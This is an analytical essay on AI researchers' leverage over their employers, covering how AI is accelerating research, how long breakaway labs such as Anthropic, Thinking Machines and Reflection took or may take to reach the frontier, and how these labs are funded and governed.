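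How much of Anthropic's recent progress came from compute is disputed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and METR thought the main reason by far was now that AI was doing more of the research.

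According to Tadepalli, METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. He argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Either explanation is discouraging for people who leave, because the employer keeps both the internal AI models and the research chips.

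### How quickly know-how goes stale

Anthropic told METR that it was redacting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that its know-how would help competitors considerably.

But the know-how departing researchers take with them loses value quickly. If an employer's methods become six times as efficient each year, then within five months of leaving, a researcher will know methods only half as efficient as the employer's latest. At that rate, a DeepMind researcher who sat out a 12-month non-compete clause would start their next job with methods that needed six times as much compute as DeepMind's latest. Know-how may now lose value even faster. Cotra infers from METR's findings that Anthropic is discovering compute-saving methods two to three times as fast as it used to. If Anthropic's methods were previously becoming six times as efficient each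 year, they would now double in efficiency in roughly two months.

These figures apply best to specific knowledge, such as the settings for a training run or which of two designs performed better. Judgement about which experiments are worth running probably stays useful for longer. People who leave can also learn from published papers, newer hires and open-weight models. But researchers who want to found a rival have most to offer in their first months, and they lose some of that advantage while they look for chips. Their threat to leave is therefore more believable if an investor has already agreed to pay for the compute.

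### What AI agents can do of the work

Automation changes the comparison between people and chips, because a laboratory can get labour by running AI agents on its chips. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of its human researchers, up from less than one before June.

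OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they probably overstate how much of the whole job agents can do. In the six months before the September report, a person still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

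The agents are expensive. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Equipping 50 researchers like OpenAI's median researcher would cost a new laboratory about $30 million a year at list prices. A well-funded start-up could afford this, but a few friends with savings could not. The new laboratory would also be limited to models that are on sale, and existing laboratories often have stronger ones they have not yet released. Anthropic's staff told METR informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

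The work left to people is mostly choosing and judging. OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The company expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

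### Is the power of AI workers near its peak?

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that AI researchers are weakening their own bargaining power through their work. He wrote in May 2026, just after DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, that researchers at leading companies could not yet be replaced but were racing to make themselves obsolete. Once AI can do all AI research, he argues, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with chips. He expects that to happen later than the end of 2026. Because he thinks researchers will lose their leverage before everyone else does, he urges them to think about how to use it now. Lovely wants workers to organise, and was about to publish a book on the subject, *Obsolete*.

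The fall may be less steady than Lovely suggests, because partial automation can make people more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. As technology improves, AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learns to do some that only people could do before. These two changes have opposite effects on people's bargaining power.

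Suppose an invented laboratory has 100 researchers, half of its tasks can be done only by people, and its AI does as much work as the researchers. With σ at 0.5, losing ten researchers slows research by about 5%. If the AI then does a thousand times as much work but people are still needed for 10% of the tasks, losing ten researchers slows research by about 9%, because progress on the other tasks is limited by progress on those. If people are needed for 1% of the tasks, the slowdown is only 1%, and at 0.1% it is about 0.01%. In this model, researchers' power can rise for a while and then collapse.

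OpenAI and Anthropic may still be in the rising stage. Cotra describes Anthropic's researchers as if they lived ten days for every day outside. If the company loses one of them, it loses ten days' work each day until a colleague or an agent can take over. But a company keeps an agent that works well without supervision when the agent's user leaves, and the share of tasks that agents complete unaided doubled in seven months.

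A company could also cut its staff as AI agents improve. Each remaining researcher would be responsible for more of the work, and 50 people can agree on a demand more easily than 2,000. However, the researchers it let go would be looking for jobs, and many of them could replace someone who resigned, perhaps after a few weeks of catching up. Researchers could therefore become easier to replace even as each job became more important.

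A small group is also cheaper to buy off. Lovely recounts how DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about how it would use their inventions. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. This happened long before compute became as expensive as it is now, and the founders were about as hard to replace as anyone in the field.

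Refusing to work on one project may hurt an employer less than resigning, because the employer can use the chips for something else. When OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, compute for training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers used more compute on other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. If researchers refused to work on one dangerous model, their employer might likewise move that model's chips to another project within days. Refusing could still be worthwhile if the other project was safer.

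Some of DeepMind's union members have considered "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini but continue with minor updates. Such a strike would work only if managers couldn't get the important work done another way. AI agents could already do some of it, though probably not choose what to try next. If OpenAI meets its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, agents might be able to make that choice too.

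The most important decisions for safety, among those OpenAI lists as human, are whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Senior managers usually make these decisions, not the researchers who might threaten to leave. Automation could therefore take power away from most of an AI company's staff even while people remain in charge of it.

If researchers' power will soon decline, a promise from their employer is worth less to them. Managers can agree to a demand while the researchers are hard to replace and break the agreement once they are easier to replace. DeepMind's founders had a lot of power when they sold the company in 2014. By Lovely's account, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, and Google agreed never to let militaries use DeepMind's technology and to have an independent ethics board oversee any AI with general abilities. The board met only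 once, in 2015.

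## How long breakaway laboratories take to reach the frontier

DeepMind's founders stayed at Google in 2017, so nobody can say whether a laboratory of their own would have kept up with the frontier. The best evidence on *q*, the chance that people who resign will build a successful rival, is the record of laboratories founded by researchers who did leave. Managers estimating *q* today can look at one clear success, Anthropic, and at several younger laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but are still far from the frontier.

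### When Anthropic caught up

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale and covers models released since the start of 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

The oldest Anthropic model on the index is Claude 2, from July 2023. It scored 119.5, behind only two versions of GPT-4. That placed it among the five most capable models, the standard for frontier parity, about 30 months after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021. An earlier Claude model may have met the standard sooner, but the index does not include one.

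Claude 2 ranked third because only OpenAI had better models, but it was nearly seven points behind GPT-4. The best score was rising by about six points a year at the time, so Anthropic was roughly a year behind. Anthropic first took the top score in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, 38 months after its founding, but its lead of 0.3 points was far too small for the index to measure reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 1.2 points that June, which was still within the margin of error. Depending on how strictly one judges, Anthropic took between 30 months (to Claude 2) and 42 months (to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to catch up.

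The table applies the top-five standard to Anthropic and five other laboratories. Two of them, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, were not breakaways and are included for comparison. Each model's rank is its position on Epoch AI's index at release. The index counts each version of a model separately.

| Laboratory | Founded | First model in the top five | Months from founding |
|---|---|---|---|
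| Anthropic | around the turn of 2021 | Claude 2, July 2023 (third) | about 30 |
| xAI (comparison) | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 (third) | 18 to 30 |
| DeepSeek (comparison) | before November 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (fifth) | at least 6 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | none by late November 2026 | 32 so far |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none by late November 2026 | 29 so far |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | none by late November 2026 | 21 so far |

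Passing this test can be weak evidence that a laboratory has caught up. DeepSeek-V2 held fifth place for six days, until OpenAI released GPT-4o. The French company Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, held it for three days in February 2024. DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence because it came second in January 2025, three points behind OpenAI's o1.

### What the comparisons add

xAI reached the top five about as quickly as Anthropic had, two years later, when the frontier was much more expensive to reach. A very rich founder can evidently buy a place there. This is only partly a point for the capital view, since Musk could use the money to hire experienced researchers as well as to buy chips. DeepSeek's success suggests that people outside the leading American laboratories can work out most of what insiders know, which makes the know-how of someone who resigns less of a rarity.

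By adding to the competition, both companies also reduce the damage that one more rival would do to an incumbent (*D* in the bargaining formula). In July 2023, a customer who was unhappy with OpenAI had one other good supplier. By July 2026, nine companies had models that scored above 150 on Epoch AI's index, so a tenth would have to share the unhappy customers with the rest.

### The newer breakaways

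Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines with about two dozen researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after its founding. Inkling scored 41 on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which reported that this was the best result for an American model that anyone can download (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026). It ranked thirteenth among all models. Thinking Machines itself said that Inkling was "not the strongest model available today" (Ghaffary, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, 2026).

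Inkling and Claude 2 were about equally far behind the frontier, although Inkling's thirteenth place makes it look like a much weaker start. On Epoch AI's index, Inkling and a smaller version called Inkling-Small scored 12 to 14 points below the leader. The best score now rises by 14 points a year, so they were about a year behind, level with the best models of summer 2025. Claude 2's lag could have been anywhere from five months to two years, given the margin of error on its score. On the central estimates, Thinking Machines got within a year of the frontier in 17 months, while Anthropic took 30. Inkling ranked lower largely because it had more competitors, eight of which had a better model than either version of Inkling.

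Thinking Machines had two advantages over the early Anthropic. It had raised $2 billion before it released a model, whereas Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in all of 2023. It could also train on the output of other companies' finished models, a technique called distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Distillation lets a newcomer quickly and cheaply approach the level of the models it copies, but offers less help in passing them.

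More compute did not guarantee a better model. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each piece of text and Inkling-Small uses 12 billion, yet the larger model scored no better. Thinking Machines Lab's next release, Inkling 2 Small, did improve. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it a score of 31 on a later, harder version of Artificial Analysis's index. The tenth-ranked entry on that version scored more than 50.

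Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. The company missed its early-2026 target for releasing its main model, Beam 1.0, which came out on 16 October 2026, 31 months after the founding. Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, where a model needed 54 to place fifth. It also trailed the best Chinese models on a test of command-line work, according to the companies' own published results (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

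The 31 months overstate how long Reflection spent on Beam. The company began by building coding agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, dates Reflection's change of direction to October 2025, when Reflection raised $2 billion to become an open frontier laboratory. The large cluster it rented came online only in June 2026. Beam took a year from the change of direction.

Inkling's 41 and Beam's 30 are not comparable because they come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, which is rescaled when its tests change. In October, on the version that gave Beam 30, Inkling scored about 25. FutureSearch notes that after another change on 27 October, Beam's score became 18.

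Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy after leaving OpenAI, had released no model, product or paper after 29 months. The company says it will make only one product, a safe superintelligence. In August 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that a launch might be near, but none followed. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives a 3% chance of any public release or announcement before 2027 and a 40% chance that nothing appears by the end of 2028.

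A laboratory as secretive as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence could count as reaching frontier parity only if experts credibly judged its unreleased model to be good enough. In the meantime, OpenAI, his former employer, has little evidence of how capable the laboratory is, and might dismiss it as a rival or overestimate it.

### Chasing a moving frontier

A newcomer has to reach the level that the leaders will have when it arrives, not the level they had when it set out. If every laboratory improves at a steady rate, the time to catch up is

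years = gap ÷ (newcomer's gain per year − frontier's gain per year).

A hypothetical laboratory that starts 30 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index and gains 20 points a year would need five years to catch up, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and the gap closes by only 6. In that time the laboratory would improve by 100 points, more than three times the original gap. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step, the frontier was gaining only 6 points a year. If the frontier were still moving at that rate, the same laboratory would catch up in just over two years.

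| Newcomer's gain per year | Frontier gains 6 | Frontier gains 14 | Frontier gains 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 3 years | 15 years | never |
| 20 points | 2.1 years | 5 years | never |
| 30 points | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 15 years |

The last column accounts for the possibility that the frontier is speeding up. If the frontier doubled its pace, as METR found Anthropic's models had done, a newcomer that was catching up in the middle column could fall behind even if its own pace stayed the same.

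Real laboratories improve in jumps. xAI reached the frontier by spending billions of dollars, but that spending has not kept it there. Between December 2024 and July 2025, its best score rose by 16 points while the frontier rose by 11, which brought Grok 4 within a point of the lead. Over the next 13 months, xAI gained only 9 points while the frontier gained 15. By November 2026, its best score on Artificial Analysis's index was 35.5, well outside the top ten, according to FutureSearch. Meta was also outside the top ten, with 50.1.

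Newcomers can move faster than the leaders for a while by copying methods that others have already paid to discover, but incumbents are making this harder. Anthropic has added defences that greatly reduce how much smaller laboratories can learn by distilling its models. The leaders also have internal AI agents and many users, which help them move ahead.

A laboratory could have the fourth-best model-building team in the world and still fail the top-five standard, because one company can hold several of the five places. In mid-August 2026, the five best models on Epoch AI's index all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, versions of Claude Fable 5.2 with different settings filled three of the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index, and three companies held the entire top ten.

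The newcomers look somewhat closer to the frontier if each company counts only once. On that basis, Thinking Machines was tenth on Epoch AI's index in August, about six points below Alibaba in fifth place. The frontier advances six points in five months. Thinking Machines had not caught up by either count, but it was much closer to the companies just behind the leaders than to the leaders themselves.

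### Forecasts for six new laboratories

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-known new laboratories will first have a frontier model. Its criteria are almost the same as those for frontier parity, except that experts' judgement counts only for a laboratory that releases no models. The forecaster gives each laboratory a 50% chance of reaching the frontier by the median date and an 80% chance of reaching it within the interval.

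| Laboratory | Led by | Founded | Money raised | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | about $8bn | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | March 2024 | about $4.6bn | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | February 2025 | over $2bn | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
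| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | late 2025 | $1.1bn | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | August 2026 | first round still open | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | late 2025 | about $1bn | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The forecasts are based mainly on how much larger the incumbents are. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have the most compute of the six at the end of 2028, at about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI is building towards ten. Several intervals end in "never", partly because FutureSearch also allows for a bigger company buying a laboratory before it catches up.

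These dates are less precise than they look. FutureSearch's page on Safe Superintelligence gives June 2030, ten months earlier than the table, and an earlier analysis put it at early 2029. *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*, also from FutureSearch, gives June 2030 for Thinking Machines, 19 months earlier than the table. The page on Reflection gives June 2034, nearly three years later than the table. The forecaster has revised the estimates several times, so the pages probably quote different versions. These differences are small compared with the intervals, which span more than a decade, but they are a good reason to read the medians as "some time in the 2030s".

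There is little record yet for judging these forecasts. FutureSearch expected Reflection to release its main model in late January 2027, with an 80% range starting in mid-October 2026. Reflection released Beam at the very start of that range, more than three months earlier than forecast. In August, FutureSearch gave Safe Superintelligence a 38% chance of showing something by the end of the year, which now looks too high.

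An incumbent may care more about whether any breakaway laboratory reaches the frontier than about whether a particular one does. FutureSearch gives five of the six laboratories at least a 10% chance each of reaching it by August 2029. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the five would succeed by then would be at least 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The true figure is probably lower, because faster progress at the frontier would hold all of them back at once. Even so, a manager who considers each laboratory unlikely to succeed could underestimate the chance that one of them will.

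FutureSearch contributed to the timelines behind *AI 2027*, and its own forecast puts superhuman AI at around 2031. It predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence by the time any of the six breakaway laboratories has "anything serious". It concludes that investors in these laboratories must be expecting AI to plateau.

That conclusion is too strong, because an investor could expect superintelligence soon and think that Sutskever or Silver has found a quicker way to it. Another might expect to sell its stake. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and Nvidia was in talks in October 2026 that could have led to its buying Reflection. But if the forecaster is right about the incumbents, a safety-minded researcher gains almost no leverage by threatening to build a rival by 2031, since the decisions they want to influence will already have been made.

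### A small sample with missing failures

Only four of the laboratories in the parity table are breakaways, and one of them has caught up. Even if they were a fair sample, one success in four would be statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

This sample of breakaway laboratories is skewed towards successes. People study Anthropic because it succeeded, and laboratories that fail or are sold tend to drop out of the comparison. Epoch AI's index has no models from Noam Shazeer's Character.AI or from Inflection AI, another start-up of the period. Adding such companies would lower the success rate, though some may never have tried to build a leading model.

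The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because most of these laboratories are young. Thinking Machines was 21 months old in November 2026. At that age, Anthropic was nine months away from releasing Claude 2. Only Reflection has passed the age at which Anthropic reached the top five, and it spent much of that time on other work. Thinking Machines would match Anthropic's pace if it reached the top five by about August 2027. FutureSearch thinks this is unlikely. It puts the chance of Thinking Machines entering even the top ten before 2028 at 14% on one page and 5% on another.

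Anthropic's timing may also be impossible to repeat. The company started when compute bills were far smaller and only one company was clearly ahead. Someone who leaves to start a laboratory today would have to catch up with a frontier that moves more than twice as fast and compete with several well-funded companies close behind it.

### Laboratories that aim at something else

Some of the late dates in FutureSearch's table reflect a laboratory's plans more than its prospects. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks systems should learn from their own experience instead of human data. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and AMI Labs is building systems that model the physical world. A breakthrough by either might not show up on a leaderboard of language tests.

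Dean's Discovery Loop aims to automate the cycle of experiments in machine-learning research. FutureSearch expects it to rely mostly on other companies' models, which would make it as much a customer of the incumbents as a rival. Thinking Machines sells tools for adapting models to a customer's work, and is betting that businesses care more about this than about having the smartest model.

Even if a breakaway laboratory takes longer to reach the frontier because it has a different goal, the delay still weakens researchers' leverage. If Google knows that a departing researcher wants to build something that won't compete with Gemini for a decade, it has less to fear from the departure. The exception is an approach that might make Gemini obsolete, but managers who believed in one would probably want to fund it themselves.

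### Whether a rival has to catch up to do damage

A rival could take an incumbent's customers without having one of the five best models. Many tasks do not need the best model, and Ghaffary reports that some businesses, worried about rising AI bills, have turned to free Chinese models for some of their work. Reflection is trying to win such customers with a model that costs less to use because it finishes each task with less text. Thinking Machines lets customers adapt and run a model themselves.

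So far the sums are tiny. A source told TechCrunch in September 2026 that Thinking Machines' sales were running at more than $100 million a year, which is about what Anthropic earns in half a day. FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2027 is $460 million a year. A cheaper model could cost incumbents far more by forcing them to cut prices for everyone than by taking some of their customers. But one more cheap supplier adds little to that pressure, because Chinese companies already offer better open models than any American breakaway has released.

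A new laboratory can do more harm to its rivals by hiring their researchers, whether or not it ever reaches the frontier. Thinking Machines hired researchers from OpenAI well before it had anything to sell, and OpenAI lost their work from the day they left. Reflection grew from about 60 people to 230 in under a year, and FutureSearch expects Reflection to have 14 former senior staff of the three leading laboratories by August 2027.

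But a departure can be reversed if the new laboratory struggles. Three of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and another, Lilian Weng, joined OpenAI in July, the month Inkling came out. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta a year after co-founding it. An incumbent that expects a breakaway to fall behind can wait and try to rehire the best people who left.

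## Who pays for breakaway laboratories and what the money demands

A laboratory years behind the frontier survives only while somebody pays for its chips. Whoever pays can ask for something in return, perhaps including changes to the policies the founders left their old employer to protect. OpenAI and DeepMind faced this problem before Anthropic existed.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind gave up

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2017 its founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise in donations. Their emails became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued the company in 2024.

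OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that this could give one man absolute control over the most powerful AI. Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he wrote that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

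Musk and his opponents each published the emails that suited their case, so the emails are weak evidence of motives. They are better evidence of what building AI costs, because the two sides disagreed about most things but agreed about that.

In March 2019, OpenAI, which had depended on one donor, set up a company beneath the non-profit that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, which left OpenAI dependent on Microsoft for cloud computing.

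Later investors demanded that OpenAI restructure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

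The non-profit kept its formal power. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every company director. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. But many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair sits only on the non-profit's board, which partly answers this concern.

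DeepMind already had a rich owner, Google, but its leaders tried to separate from it in 2017. They considered using a legal form that British charities use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. They stayed after the pay rises that Lovely describes, but kept negotiating until Google ended the talks in April 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

DeepMind was in a weak position to seek independence because it lost £477 million in 2019 and earned nearly all its revenue from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It would have needed Google's consent, since Google owned the technology, and another backer willing to cover such losses. Its founders were among the hardest people in the field to replace, but this got them more money, not more independence.

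### Votes and cash

Formal control means the legal right to decide, usually through votes at shareholders' meetings or on the board. An investor without votes can still have great influence if the laboratory will soon need more money. For example, a founder might hold every vote in a laboratory that has $600 million in the bank and spends $100 million a month. The founder wants to test the next model for another eight months, but the money will run out in six. New investors can refuse to invest unless the model comes out sooner, which gives them something close to a veto.

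A supplier can have the same power if a laboratory cannot quickly replace its chips. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire the staff helped force the board to take Sam Altman back. Assessing a laboratory's dependence on its funders therefore means considering how long it could carry on if its main backer refused further support, as well as who holds the votes.

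### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on the risks of AI. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in little more than a day.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, in April 2022, including about $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed seven months later. Anthropic had already received the money, and Dario Amodei later said FTX's shares carried no votes or board seat. The collapse therefore did little direct harm, but Anthropic had lost its most likely backer for the next round. Google soon invested about $300 million.

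From then on, Anthropic's largest backers were also its suppliers, and their clearest demand was that it buy from them. Amazon committed $8 billion between September 2023 and November 2024, and Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships of this kind require the AI company to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

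Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Its public share sale in November brought in $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic 2026). Seven chip and computing companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

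Suppliers had already promised some of this money on conditions. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from it. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery milestones, and it paid $2.5 billion of that early. After the sale, the two companies can no longer withhold this combined total of about $12.5 billion.

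Anthropic depends much less on its next funding round than it did. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had $131 billion on hand before the sale. With the new money, it could cover the $70.7 billion due under its contracts in the year to September 2027 more than three times over. But those payments come to about $194 million a day, slightly more than its average daily sales in the third quarter, and it owes them whether or not it releases a new model. It could afford to hold a model back for several months. Over a longer period, it needs sales to keep growing because its commitments total about $900 billion.

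Suppliers' contracts also give them rights that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has tried to change its safety policy.

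### How Anthropic shields its board

Anthropic divides its stock into classes so that its investors do not choose its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Shares 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
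| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote for a director or trustee.

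The founders' single Class F share has no claim on profits, so they can give away most of their wealth without losing control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

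This is a strong defence against a shareholder revolt or a hostile takeover. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with Twitter. Law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to turn down such an offer.

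The structure offers weaker protection against the company's own leaders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that he had found no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to provide good governance more than expertise in AI safety.

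Even without approving each release, the trust has some power over the chief executive, because it picks most of the directors and they can replace him if they think he is taking unacceptable risks. OpenAI's board used the same power in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic's trustees would likewise have to consider whether the staff would follow a dismissed chief executive elsewhere.

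The share price still gives Anthropic's managers reason to worry under this structure, even though public shareholders cannot outvote the founders and no shareholder can dismiss the managers. Shareholders can sell, and if the price falls, Anthropic's employees lose much of their pay and rivals can hire them more easily.

### Who pays for the newer laboratories

The newer breakaway laboratories have far less money than Anthropic. Even founders with voting control cannot keep their laboratories running for long without support from a few outside companies.

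| Laboratory | Main backers | Source of compute | Known control or exit rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Nvidia, Alphabet, venture capital firms | Google's chips at first, now also Nvidia's | Not public |
| Thinking Machines | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia | Nvidia systems and Google's cloud | Mira Murati reportedly has the deciding vote on the board |
| Reflection AI | Nvidia, venture capital firms | A SpaceX data centre | Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice |
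| Ineffable Intelligence | Sequoia, Nvidia, Google, the British government | Nvidia chips on Google's cloud | Not public |

Safe Superintelligence announced its first $1 billion in September 2024, but most of what is known about its later funding comes from outside the company. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had bought stakes, but could not establish the terms. Google had confirmed only that it was selling the laboratory access to its chips. Nvidia confirmed a further investment in July 2026 without giving a figure. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that Bloomberg put the deal at several billion dollars, while FutureSearch says it was $5 billion. Estimates of the laboratory's total funding range from just over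 $7 billion to about $8 billion.

Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence only after the laboratory, which has published nothing, gave it rare access to its secret research. The laboratory wanted Nvidia's chips and expects roughly ten times as much compute in return.

This funding shows that investors will support a laboratory that doesn't rush out products. Sutskever promised to sell nothing until he had a safe superintelligence, and he raised more than any of the other newcomers. But with no sales, the laboratory depends entirely on investors' patience. If it reached the 0.29 gigawatts that FutureSearch expects by the end of 2028, its compute would cost about $2.5 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt. Eight billion dollars would cover about three years of compute, with nothing left for salaries.

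Thinking Machines is the clearest example of how little formal control can achieve. Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's board vote outweighs those of all the other directors combined. That control did not stop several co-founders from leaving, and it does not give her the money to buy chips.

Nvidia agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least one gigawatt of its next-generation systems, starting in early 2027, and made what it called a "significant investment" in the company. Neither company would disclose the size of the stake, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*. A full gigawatt would cost about $8.5 billion a year, roughly four times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025. Its sales are little more than $100 million a year, so it will need either much larger funding rounds or a supplier willing to wait for payment. It will probably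 install the systems in stages, which gives it time to raise the money but also gives Nvidia some influence over how fast it grows.

Reflection has the least secure compute. It pays SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, $150 million a month for space at a data centre, FutureSearch reports. SpaceX could take the chips back with 90 days' notice. Reflection released its Beam model about four months after the cluster came online, so it could lose the chips before finishing a similar project.

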